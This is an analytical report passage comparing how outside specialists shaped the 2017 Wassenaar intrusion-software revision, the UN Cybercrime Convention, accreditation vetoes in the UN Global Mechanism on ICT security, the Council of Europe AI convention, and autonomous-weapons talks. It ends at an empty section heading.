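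In a letter of 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would not enact the controls and would instead try to have them removed from the Wassenaar list (Hall, 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). From June 2016, two outside specialists, Iain Mulholland and Katie Moussouris, attended the group's technical meetings with the US team. Moussouris, who founded a security company and specializes in how researchers report flaws, writes in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that she and Mulholland helped to clarify the language and did not represent any US government department.

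In December 2016 the US team failed in its first attempt to persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower wording. Members of Congress from both parties urged the new administration to try again, and the Wassenaar members agreed to changes on 6 December 2017.

The faulty wording had therefore stood for four years. The correction came about three years and four months after the computer scientists' paper, and 18 months after the outside specialists joined the talks. Wassenaar members can revise their lists every December, so they passed up three earlier chances to fix it. The delay came mostly from the need to persuade every member that the text was wrong, because the group decides by consensus.

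National rules took even longer. The United States never applied the 2013 version, and it put the revised controls into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

It is hard to tell how much damage the old wording did in the meantime. Moussouris says uncertainty had led researchers to censor themselves, even in the United States. She also argues that licensing could have delayed the response to an attack such as the 2017 WannaCry outbreak by days or weeks, though this delay is hypothetical.

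### What the specialists changed

The 2017 revision made three main changes. Part of the control on software had covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software, and governments narrowed it to products for the "command and control" of intrusion software. They exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also excluded products that only provide basic updates.

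Other delegations were reluctant because the second change depends on why someone sends an item. Arms control officials generally dislike such exemptions, since an exporter can lie about the purpose. Moussouris told the trade publication CyberScoop that the US negotiators overcame this reluctance with specific technical examples showing that the old wording would affect more activity than any government could manage. She also estimated that 90% of the work went into definitions (*The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*). Countries disagreed, for instance, about whether "technology" includes software.

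A specialist in the room is most useful in arguments of this kind. A diplomat can report that industry is worried, but may not be able to answer when another delegation asks whether a narrower phrase would solve the problem. Moussouris was describing her own success, but others also praised the result, including the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and Symantec, a large security company.

Symantec nevertheless thought the basic fault remained, because governments had added exemptions without changing the definition of intrusion software. Hinck made a similar point about legitimate security products used for neither disclosure nor incident response. The new text is more accurate than the old one because it covers fewer things that the drafters never meant to control. But it may be harder to enforce, because officials now have to judge what someone intended to do with a file. The members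 partly allowed for this by adding a note that national authorities can still check whether exporters are complying.

### Outsiders at the cybercrime talks

Russia first pushed for the UN Convention against Cybercrime, and many campaign groups and technology companies distrusted it from the start. The convention requires countries to criminalize certain acts and to help each other investigate them and collect electronic evidence.

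The talks on the UN cybercrime convention were unusually open. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), NGOs with consultative status at ECOSOC could attend, as could other campaign groups, universities and companies that the negotiating committee had approved. In a joint statement, Global Partners Digital (2026) and other civil society groups recall that outsiders contributed "significant legal and technical expertise". CADE's *Digital-rights groups warn UN Cybercrime Convention risks weak oversight* reports that digital rights groups regard the process as a widely praised precedent. Outsiders could follow the drafts and comment on them, whereas the computer scientists who criticised the Wassenaar wording could comment only after governments had adopted it.

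In February 2024, EFF sent the committee a letter on behalf of 124 signatories. They included Moussouris, university researchers, and companies such as HackerOne, which helps organisations receive reports of flaws. The signatories warned that the draft could criminalise much of their work.

The signatories' main concern was that the draft protected people whose testing the owner had authorised, but not researchers who found a flaw without permission. For example, a researcher might notice that a hospital's website exposes patient records, open one to make sure, and then tell the hospital. The signatories argued that asking first is often impractical, because researchers can't know in advance what they will find.

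The letter went through the draft article by article. The article numbers below follow the final text and were one lower in the draft. The adopted wording comes from the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

| Article | What the researchers wanted | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 7: illegal access | A crime only if the person bypasses an effective security measure and intends harm; protection for good-faith research | Covers intentional access "without right"; countries may also require a security breach or dishonest intent |
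| 8: illegal interception | Intent to harm or defraud | Countries may require dishonest or criminal intent |
| 9: interference with data | Intent to harm or defraud, and serious harm | Countries may require serious harm |
| 10: interference with systems | Intent to harm or defraud, and serious harm | Covers only "serious hindering" of a system; no requirement of harmful intent |
| 11: misuse of devices | Narrower scope, with clear safeguards in the other four articles | Covers only tools intended for those four offences; exempts "authorized testing" |

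All five articles apply only to intentional acts, but in Articles 7 to 10 the person need only have meant to do the act, not to cause any harm. The researcher who opened the hospital record did so intentionally, so whether they committed a crime would depend on how their country interpreted "without right" and whether it had adopted the optional limits.

The researchers also wanted governments to delete a paragraph that lets authorities compel "any individual" who knows a computer system to help with a search. They feared that police would use it to bypass a company and pressure its engineers. Governments had agreed on the full paragraph by June 2024, when EFF (2024) complained that they had acted on none of its recommendations.

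Governments narrowed some of the wording during the talks. The United Nations' *Consolidated negotiating document on the general provisions and the provisions on criminalization* (2022) listed "downloading" and "copying" as ways of interfering with data. The final text drops both, which is more accurate because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The 2022 draft also made copyright infringement an offence, and the final convention does not. Outsiders may have helped bring about these changes, but comparing the two texts can't show who asked for them.

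The exemption for authorised testing was already in the 2022 draft, so it did not result from the researchers' letter. The convention also encourages countries to recognise the contribution of legitimate security researchers, as far as their own laws permit. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that this falls far short of encouraging legal protection.

### Was the wording a mistake?

Governments had some reasons for leaving the safeguards optional. The phrase "without right" lets a country decide that good-faith research is lawful. A compulsory exemption could also help criminals who pose as researchers. Wassenaar delegates objected to exemptions based on purpose for much the same reason.

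The researchers' own proposal, that illegal access should require bypassing an effective security measure, also had weaknesses. A thief who copied every record from the unprotected hospital website might escape the charge, and a court might reasonably question whether a measure was effective if someone had bypassed it.

But the main complaint was sound. Specialists knew from long experience that broad computer crime laws could be used against people who report flaws. EFF cites the case of Joaquín Sorianello, an Argentine software developer who demonstrated a vulnerability in election systems. He faced prosecution in 2015 although the government had concluded that he did not intend to harm the systems. The negotiators could have protected honest researchers and still covered thieves by requiring harmful intent for illegal access, without also requiring a security breach.

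Industry made similar criticisms after the negotiations ended. In November 2024, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, wrote that Articles 7 to 10 did not require criminal intent or exempt good-faith research. It thought this could undermine AI safety as well as cybersecurity. The following month, HackerOne (2024) urged governments to protect researchers in the national laws implementing the treaty.

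### Why specialists did better on a delegation

Moussouris was involved in both efforts, so the quality of the advice alone can't explain the different results. At Wassenaar, she spent 18 months in the technical meetings where governments worked out the definitions. On the UN convention, she signed a letter and spoke to the press, telling Assured (2024), for example, that the article on illegal access could ban any testing without explicit prior approval. Other signatories may have lobbied delegates in person, but as observers they still needed a government to propose their wording.

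The failure in December 2016 shows that a seat on a delegation was not enough. Before the specialists joined the US team in June 2016, public comments and pressure from Congress had already persuaded the government that the text was wrong, and it had decided in March to renegotiate. The specialists then helped it find wording that others would accept. On the UN convention, no government seems to have made protection for researchers a condition of its agreement.

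This may be because the two texts threatened different groups. The export controls would have affected the everyday business of a large American industry and required the US government to process the licences. The UN articles put individual researchers at risk, and many governments probably saw little new in them. The researchers acknowledged in their letter that the main offences closely followed the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty from 2001. A government whose law already matched that treaty could adopt the UN wording with few changes to domestic law.

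Some governments may also have preferred the familiar wording because they feared something worse. Russia wanted the convention to cover many more offences, so Western delegations had reason to keep to language they already knew. The researchers replied that the past two decades had exposed the old wording's faults and that several countries had since passed laws to protect their work. They had the better technical argument, but reopening the text could have revived other disputes.

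Timing also helps to explain the result. By November 2022 the draft already contained most of the features that the researchers criticised 15 months later. EFF says it raised its concerns throughout the negotiation, so the committee had earlier warning. But a joint letter from 124 signatories might have had more effect before governments started to agree on individual articles.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN process, because the Wassenaar specialists got their text corrected four years after adoption and the UN convention is only two years old. Both texts were too broad when governments first adopted them. Admitting outsiders to the UN sessions did not prevent that, although the convention might have been worse without them. The Wassenaar group could correct its text in a single annual decision once its members agreed. The UN convention has not yet entered into force, and the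 governments that will oversee it have not agreed on rules for their meetings.

### Ratification and the dispute over observers

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, and it gained 72 signatories in Hanoi the following October. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories by early December 2026, including Australia, Canada and the UK, but not the United States. Only three countries have ratified the convention, which needs 40 parties to enter into force. It is open for signature until the end of 2026, according to UNODC.

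The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that Azerbaijan has formally limited the offence of illegal access to people who breach security measures to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. Azerbaijan also requires serious harm for the offence of interfering with data. Both limits are close to what the researchers wanted in every country. Neither Qatar nor Viet Nam has made such a declaration, though their own laws may contain similar limits. Researchers often test systems in other countries, so protection at home covers only part of their risk.

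Once the convention enters into force, a regular conference of its parties will review how countries apply it. Governments met in Vienna in January 2026 to settle the conference's rules of procedure but could not agree on who may observe. Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, an NGO, reports that the committee's staff had drafted two models. The first gave ECOSOC-accredited groups an automatic right to attend. The EU, other Western states, Japan and some Latin American countries favoured this kind of broad access, while the African Group, Russia, Iran and North Korea preferred the second model, which would vet applicants much more strictly.

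Much of the argument was about the conference's subsidiary bodies, the smaller groups that would work on technical subjects. Opponents of access wanted to reserve these for governments and to limit what observers could discuss, particularly criticism of governments. They also wanted states to have broad rights to object to any organisation. In separate UN talks on states' own cyber operations, a single government can already exclude an expert group. The chair offered a compromise on the last day, but the African Group formally rejected it, and the chair said afterwards that "cybercriminals are very happy with the result".

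Supporters of closed meetings have a precedent in the UN treaty on organised crime, whose rules keep observers out of its working groups. Tennant's organisation considers this one of the main reasons that treaty's review system is failing. As an NGO, it has an obvious interest in better access, but it is reasonable to worry that a review will miss problems if it relies mainly on what governments report about themselves. The treaty also lets a state object to an individual group, and the objection then goes to the conference. Global Partners Digital (2025) complains that this approach has led to arbitrary exclusions.

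For security researchers, access to the subsidiary bodies probably matters more than access to the main sessions. If several countries prosecuted people for reporting flaws, a technical working group would be the natural place to compare the cases and suggest how to interpret "without right". If observers were excluded from the group, researchers would again depend on a government to raise the matter.

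Governments continued the discussion informally after January, with little information for outsiders, and a Mexican proposal became the basis for the talks. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the rules on observers were still unsettled in late November. The next formal session is due in January 2027.

Governments are also due to consider a supplementary protocol in January. It could add the missing protection for researchers, but most of the proposals that Anjum and Abdalla describe would create new offences or police powers. Russia's draft includes a catch-all clause for other unlawful acts that use computer systems and cause substantial harm. China proposes making it a crime to intentionally use AI to spread false information. Its proposal would also allow action against companies that provide advertising,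 payment or technical services if they "should have known" that criminals were using those services.

The EU wants evidence of a gap before governments add any offence, and wants new offences to be narrow and specific to computer crime. The UK would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties already cover the problem. Similar checks might have helped with the 2013 Wassenaar controls, where a narrower definition could have covered spyware vendors without covering the people who defend against them. These checks would work better with specialists present, because a government that has never dealt with a report of a software flaw may not notice that a new offence covers the people who send such reports.

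## UN talks on state cyber operations: one government can exclude an expert group

The cybercrime convention deals with criminals, while governments discuss their own hacking, including attacks on other countries' hospitals and power grids, in separate UN talks on international security. Companies own much of the infrastructure at stake and often detect an attack before any government knows how large it is. But a single government can keep a company or any other outside organisation out of the formal meetings. In 2026 governments kept out more than half of the organisations that applied.

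### From temporary groups to a permanent forum

The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in 1998. Since 2004 it has set up six groups of government experts and two working groups open to every member state. The second working group met from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) describes how the group reached consensus on three annual reports and a final one.

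The talks have produced voluntary norms instead of a treaty. Under these norms, for example, states should cooperate in responding to cyber incidents and take reasonable steps to stop anyone from using their territory for unlawful attacks. Governments accept that international law applies to their cyber operations, but they disagree about how, and some want new or binding rules. The working group's most practical result was a directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident.

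The group also agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which began work in March 2026 and decides by consensus. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*, it runs in five-year cycles that end with a review. In each of the first four years it holds a plenary and a meeting of two "dedicated thematic groups", which are smaller and less formal. Egriselda López of El Salvador chairs it for the first two years.

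### One objection is enough

UNODA, the UN disarmament office that staffs the Global Mechanism, publishes the rules for outside organisations. An organisation applies during a yearly window and describes its relevant work. If admitted under the non-objection procedure, it can attend plenaries and review conferences for the rest of the five-year cycle. It can speak at a session set aside for outside organisations, and sometimes after governments have finished speaking.

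A government that objects to an organisation must tell the chair but does not have to give a reason. The chair passes on what she learns to the other governments and may hold informal consultations for up to three months. She can then propose admitting the organisation, but only if there is consensus, which the objecting government can block.

In 2026 the deadline for applications was 30 April and the deadline for objections was 20 May. López told the July plenary that she had contacted the eight governments that objected and invited them to talk to the organisations concerned. All eight kept their objections, and she could not add any organisations to the list, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

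Canada and Chile nevertheless consider these rules more transparent than the old working group's, because the chair must now report back and governments can debate the objections in public. The publicity does not seem to have discouraged objections, since governments blocked more organisations in 2026 than in 2022. The number of governments needed to exclude an organisation matters more, because under the one-third rule that the climate talks use, a government would need dozens of others to join its objection.

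### Comparing 2022 and 2026

The figures for 2022 come from CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*, and those for 2026 from the Netherlands' speech at the July plenary.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 86 | 92 |
| Blocked | 32 | 50 |
| Share blocked | 37% | 54% |

Russia alone blocked 43 of the 50 organisations in 2026. Other speakers in July gave different totals. The EU agreed that governments had blocked 50 organisations but said 70 had applied, possibly because it left out those with consultative status at ECOSOC. The 2022 figure of 86 applicants also leaves out such organisations, and 17 of them took part in addition to the 54 that governments admitted. If this omission explains the EU's different total, the comparable share of applicants blocked rose from 37% to about 71%, considerably more than the table suggests.

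The UK said that Russia had objected to more than half of all applicants, which is true of 43 out of 70 but not of 43 out of 92. At a later session, according to the United Nations transcripts, a speaker for a youth organisation mentioned objections to "more than 60" entities. She may have been counting objections instead of organisations, because several governments can object to the same applicant. The best-supported figure is 50 out of 92, which *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) also gives.

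Governments on different sides of the talks seem to have used the procedure in 2022. The organisations they blocked included Microsoft, the think tank Chatham House and FIRST, an association of teams that respond to cyber incidents. They also included Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and two Russian institutes, one of them MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains diplomats.

A block does not always last. FIRST, Chatham House and MGIMO all spoke as accredited organisations in July 2026. But accreditation under the working group did not carry over to the new talks, and the UK counted six organisations that had contributed to the working group and that Russia now kept out. An institute deciding whether to spend years following the subject can't know whether it will be allowed in.

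### Russia's reasons and the EU's

Russia told the July plenary that the rules give every government the right to refuse an applicant and require outsiders to be objective and avoid politics. It said all the organisations it had refused either made unfounded political attributions of cyberattacks (public findings about who was behind them) or spread propaganda against certain countries. Cuba and Nicaragua also said outsiders should be impartial. Russia had argued similarly in December 2022, when it accused some "independent" experts of following political orders, citing as an example a ranking of countries' cyber capabilities from a research centre at Harvard (Russian Federation, 2022).

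The rules require outsiders to keep their contributions to the talks "apolitical", and the chair is supposed to enforce this. Russia applied the requirement to everything an organisation publishes. That can deprive the talks of technical knowledge, because people who investigate state hacking closely often reach a view on which state was responsible. Attributions can be wrong, and an accused government may be unable to check evidence that a company keeps secret. But as Estonia pointed out, that government could still answer the accusation in the meeting.

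Russia also gave a single general reason for 43 decisions, which makes the reason hard to test. Poland said it did not fit one of the organisations Russia had blocked, a centre for cyber law at the University of Łódź. Russia had also blocked the EU Institute for Security Studies, which had trained officials and published papers for the earlier talks.

The EU blocked Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and Estonia explained the objection in writing in July. The company's parent group holds a licence that the FSB, Russia's security service, administers, and the EU has sanctioned the group over the war in Ukraine. Estonia also said that the company had been identified as a supporter of Russian government clients, including the FSB.

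This objection was narrower than Russia's, and other governments could check the facts behind it. But it had nothing to do with competence, and a company that works on Russian networks may well know things that others don't. Russia complained in 2022 that some governments blocked applicants merely because of their country of origin. In July it asked why Russian NGOs had been refused.

Critics argue that the vetoes mainly hurt small states. New Zealand said that, as a small and remote country, it does not always have ready access to foreign specialists. Kiribati said that the excluded organisations are very often the partners that states like it depend on most. It did not dispute the right to object but asked governments to give their reasons, because concerns can often be resolved once others understand them. The United States, which objected to nobody, compared the result to holding an agricultural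 convention without farmers. Hakmeh and Kaspar make a similar case about poorer countries, and they disclose that both their employers were among those blocked.

### Did the exclusions make the reports less accurate?

Blocked organisations could still send comments to the delegates. In 2022, just after governments blocked it, Microsoft sent the working group detailed comments on that year's draft report. Microsoft (2022) objected that the draft limited the sharing of risk assessments and threat intelligence to states, although companies and researchers do much of that work. It wanted governments to discuss the security of undersea cables and satellites, and to call for "concrete measures" against hidden functions in products rather than just cooperation. It also supported a directory of industry contacts if it was linked to the governments' own directory.

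Informal meetings were open to more people. Russia thanked the chair for letting Russian organisations into one in December 2022, and the UK recalls that unaccredited groups attended another in May 2024 and contributed to it. In March 2024 the chair also invited outsiders to register for a round table on helping countries build their cyber defences (Gafoor, 2024, *Letter from OEWG Chair to Stakeholders 19 March 2024*), and FIRST says it contributed.

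Little is known about how much these contributions affected the reports. Dominioni and Persi Paoli's volume from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, draws on 3,210 statements by governments, 912 written statements and 198 working papers. But its editors concentrated on governments and left a proper study of outsiders to future research. Microsoft helps fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the volume.

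No error or gap in the working group's reports can be traced to the absence of a blocked organisation. The closest candidate is perhaps the contact directory, which governments created only for governments, even though companies handle many of the incidents it is meant for. But the chair had asked whether outsiders could create a parallel directory for industry, and Microsoft had answered him. Governments knew about the idea, so its omission can't be blamed on the vetoes.

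One likely reason the effect is so hard to find is that the reports consist largely of general commitments. They contain few detailed definitions of the kind that went wrong in the Wassenaar export controls. A specialist would find little to correct in a sentence urging states to protect critical infrastructure.

Accreditation also brings fewer benefits than the dispute over it might suggest. At the July 2026 session for outside groups, 14 organisations had four minutes each, a total of less than an hour in a week of meetings. Several spent much of their time describing their own programmes. Others made specific proposals. For example, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates in conflicts, suggested that governments work out how a ceasefire should deal with cyber operations, because nobody can count malicious code the way they count guns. A blocked organisation could have made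 the same proposal in writing and watched the plenary on the UN's webcast.

It would have missed the conversations around the meeting, where a delegate can ask what a proposal means or whether a different wording would work. Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that written comments and side events can't replace attending, because advice has less effect once a text has taken shape. They are probably right that timing matters, but Microsoft did comment on a draft, and accredited organisations don't negotiate the text either.

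### The thematic groups

The dispute may matter more in the thematic groups, where governments plan to discuss technical problems in detail. Long speeches left little time for such discussion in the old working group's plenaries, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. One thematic group will deal with emerging threats and critical infrastructure, and the other with the skills and institutions that countries need to protect themselves. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) lists Australia and Egypt as co-facilitators of the first group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as co-facilitators of the second.

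Experts are supposed to brief both groups. They are drawn from a pool of people suggested by governments. The Netherlands expects them to speak on scenarios, which should give delegates something more specific to question than a prepared statement. López wrote to governments about the pool in September and again in November, when she also sent guiding questions for the discussions.

Governments disagree about whether an objection also keeps an organisation out of these groups. Canada, the UK, Switzerland and several others say it does not, because the groups are informal. Iran says the rules do not treat informal groups differently and that every briefer should come from an accredited organisation. China and Cuba also want the plenary's rules to apply. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) reports that Russia, with Iran's support,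 had insisted at the organisational session in March on consensus for all aspects of the groups' work, including the involvement of outsiders.

The wording favours Canada's side. The accreditation rules mention only plenaries and review conferences, and the groups' mandates, which UNODA also publishes, provide for "technical experts and other stakeholders" to take part without mentioning accreditation. China made a more practical argument, warning that governments would have less confidence in conclusions reached through a looser procedure and that the groups could become little more than workshops. That could happen, but the plenary decides by consensus, so a government that distrusts a group's conclusions can already block their adoption without also preventing experts from speaking.

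The two groups are due to meet for the first time in New York from 7 to 11 December 2026, so no expert had briefed them by early December. Under Canada's reading, a friendly government could get a specialist from a blocked organisation into the pool. Under Iran's reading, one government's objection would keep that specialist out of the technical discussions too.

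## Two negotiations on AI rules: the Council of Europe convention and autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. When it negotiated a treaty on AI, it admitted outsiders to the main meetings but kept them out of the group that wrote the text. Governments finished negotiating in about two years. Campaigners, academics and the Red Cross have attended talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Those talks had produced no treaty by the end of 2025.

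### Who could attend in Strasbourg

According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 civil society and industry representatives took part as observers. Eleven states from outside the organisation also took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan. These states had no vote, but *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), an interview-based study, concludes that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. China, India and Russia were absent.

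Organisations without recognised status could join only if all the member states agreed, and Hoxtell thinks this probably reduced participation. But the negotiating committee admitted all six organisations that presented their cases in September 2022 and January 2023, so the rule seems to have done less harm than the vetoes in the UN cyber talks.

In September 2022 the committee set up a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty. The United States proposed it, and Canada and the UK spoke in support, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce, which attended as an observer.

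The United States wanted a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public, according to a Euractiv article that Statewatch, a civil liberties group, quotes in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Officials told Hoxtell that a closed group would also be faster and that leaks had been complicating the talks.

Accounts differ on whether the committee ever properly agreed to this. The Council of Europe's official *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September session records a decision, while ICC recalls no formal approval. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the secretariat had written the proposal into the minutes under American pressure.

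In January 2023 six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked to join the group drafting the Council of Europe convention, or at least to watch it in silence. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that month's session. ICC reports that the UK and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, and that the other governments agreed. A critic on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that civil society had attended every meeting of the expert committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty.

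Observers still had more formal power than in most UN talks. They could propose wording without a government sponsor in the plenaries held before and after each drafting meeting. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, also promised them the new drafts, with reasons for the changes, within days. But Hoxtell found that in practice they had little time to comment, and that confidentiality rules made it hard to consult their own members. Some repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure governments had noticed them.

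### How the text changed

Five versions of the treaty show what happened to three disputed points.

| Version | What counts as an AI system | Private companies | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | A machine-based system that informs or generates outputs such as predictions or decisions | Covered, like public bodies | National defence excluded |
| January 2023 | Mathematical software that does work associated with human intelligence | Covered, like public bodies | National defence excluded |
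| July 2023 | Mathematical software that generates content, or assists or replaces human decisions | Covered, with no separate rule | No general exclusion, but existing legal limits apply |
| December 2023 | A system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | Three competing options | Four options on national security; defence excluded |
| Final text, 2024 | Same as December | A looser duty, unless acting for a public body | National security exempt; defence excluded |

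The convention's definition of AI eventually became more accurate. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined AI by what people associate with human intelligence, which changes as they get used to machines. The definition in its *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was probably worse because, read literally, it covered a spreadsheet that averages exam marks to help a teacher decide on grades.

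The final definition comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which revised its definition on 8 November 2023. By 18 December, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) included it. The word "infers" is meant to separate AI from simpler software that only follows rules people have written. It leaves some borderline cases, such as a basic statistical model fitted to data, but it excludes the teacher's spreadsheet.

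Closing the drafting group does not seem to have damaged this part of the text. The chair and the secretariat had written the two weaker definitions, and the committee had not yet discussed the July one when it appeared. Governments then borrowed the OECD's definition, which specialists had already worked on. Companies had also wanted that wording, and got it without a seat in the group. The shared definition had a political benefit too, because it makes the treaty easier to fit together with other rules, but I think the change was mainly a technical improvement.

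The July draft also had a sentence letting the treaty's conference of parties interpret the definition as technology developed, but the final definition omits it. This may matter little because the conference can still discuss how to interpret the treaty. However, an explicit power would have made an outdated definition easier to fix.

### Companies and national security

The changes on private companies were about political scope. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied to both public and private actors. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including use by companies working for public bodies. Hoxtell attributes this to the limits of existing American law, and reports that Canada, Japan and the UK backed the US position. The EU wanted the rules to cover companies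 by default, but with governments allowed to opt out.

Under the final text (Council of Europe, 2024), governments must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, they must "address risks and impacts", and each government declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell slightly overstates the case in describing most private activity as exempt, because governments must still address the risks, although the explanatory report allows them to do so with voluntary measures.

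There was no evidence that an AI system is less likely to discriminate when a bank runs it than when a ministry does. But the compromise does make technical review harder, because an outside reviewer can check very little against the phrase "appropriate measures".

The two main powers swapped sides on national security. According to Hoxtell, US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that disregard human rights could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate to agree. EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the EU's own AI Act. The United States eventually gave way.

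Several options in the December draft exempted only "essential" security interests, and only "if" governments respected international law. The final text drops "essential" and exempts security activities "with the understanding that" they are lawful. The December draft therefore already referred to international law, in wording that reads more like a condition, although Hoxtell counts the reference in the final text as a victory for civil society.

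This change was also political, but it created a boundary that is hard to apply. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers a system with both security and other uses when a government uses it for the other purposes. A police force might use the same face recognition software to look for shoplifters and suspected spies, and outsiders would have trouble finding out which searches the treaty covered.

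The treaty also exempts most research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", a less prominent exemption that may matter more for advanced AI. It does not specify whether a model that a company uses only internally counts as made available.

It is hard to say what observers would have changed from inside the drafting group. The first draft already required assessments of AI's effects on human rights, a requirement Hoxtell credits to civil society, though observers may have helped to keep it. Observers also wanted a broad scope and no blanket security exemption, as ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) sets out, and governments knew this when they decided otherwise. Before the group began its main work, the January 2023 version had already dropped the first draft's article banning practices such as social scoring.

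### Signed, but not in force

The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, has ratified the treaty, in May 2026. The treaty has not entered into force because that requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

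Three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. If that is right, the concession on companies secured a US signature, but the treaty may never bind the United States.

### Autonomous weapons

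The Council of Europe's statute keeps it out of national defence, and the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI have civilian-only mandates. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one banning blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. Although it is called a group of experts, every party to the treaty can join it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), academics and campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots can attend its formal sessions, speak and submit papers, but governments decide by consensus.

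For years governments did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. In 2018 China proposed a definition limited to weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would have prohibited almost nothing. The UK long used a definition that required a machine to understand the intent behind its orders, which no weapon at the time could do.

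The ICRC proposed defining an autonomous weapon by what it does, which is to select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This definition includes some weapons already in service, such as certain air defence systems, so it leaves governments to decide which uses to ban and which to regulate. From 2024 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds. Its similar working description covers systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks.

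Outside experts deserve some of the credit for that, but the US Defense Department had used much the same idea in a 2012 directive. The description fits the technology far better than the Chinese or British ones did. Checking compliance would be harder, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update may be enough to remove the approval step.

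Progress on the rules has been slower. Governments endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019. At a review conference in December 2021, many wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, did not, so the conference could not agree to begin. In 2023 the group received a mandate to draft elements of an instrument, which left open whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2025, 42 states considered the rolling text good enough to negotiate from. The group was due to report to the next review conference, in November 2026, where a decision to open negotiations would again need consensus.

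### Openness or consensus?

These two cases give little support to the idea that governments work faster behind closed doors. A closed group may have saved some time in Strasbourg, if officials were right about the leaks. But the clearest delay there came from a government body, the European Commission, which Hoxtell reports deliberately slowed the talks until it had its negotiating mandate in November 2022. In Geneva, governments refused to start negotiating in 2021, and removing the campaigners would not have changed their minds.

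Earlier weapons treaties are better evidence. Governments dissatisfied with the Geneva talks left to negotiate bans on anti-personnel landmines, signed in 1997, and cluster munitions, signed in 2008. Campaigners were closely involved in both negotiations, each of which took less than two years and allowed a vote if consensus failed. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

The consensus rule is therefore a better explanation than openness, but an incomplete one, because the Council of Europe's negotiators also sought consensus. They found it more easily because most of them already wanted a treaty and the governments most likely to object were absent. They could also leave out the hardest subjects, such as national defence. Negotiators on autonomous weapons can't do that because defence is their whole subject, and several of the governments with a veto are developing the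 weapons.

The UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, held its own consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. Moving the negotiation there, or to a separate conference, would probably produce a treaty sooner, but it might not include the countries whose engineers know most about these weapons and whose armies are most likely to use them.

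## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The UN General Assembly has separated the science from the politics in its civilian work on AI. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the research. Governments then discuss how to respond at a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Unlike with the IPCC's summaries, governments don't approve the Panel's wording, but they don't have to use its findings either.

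### How the rules changed during drafting

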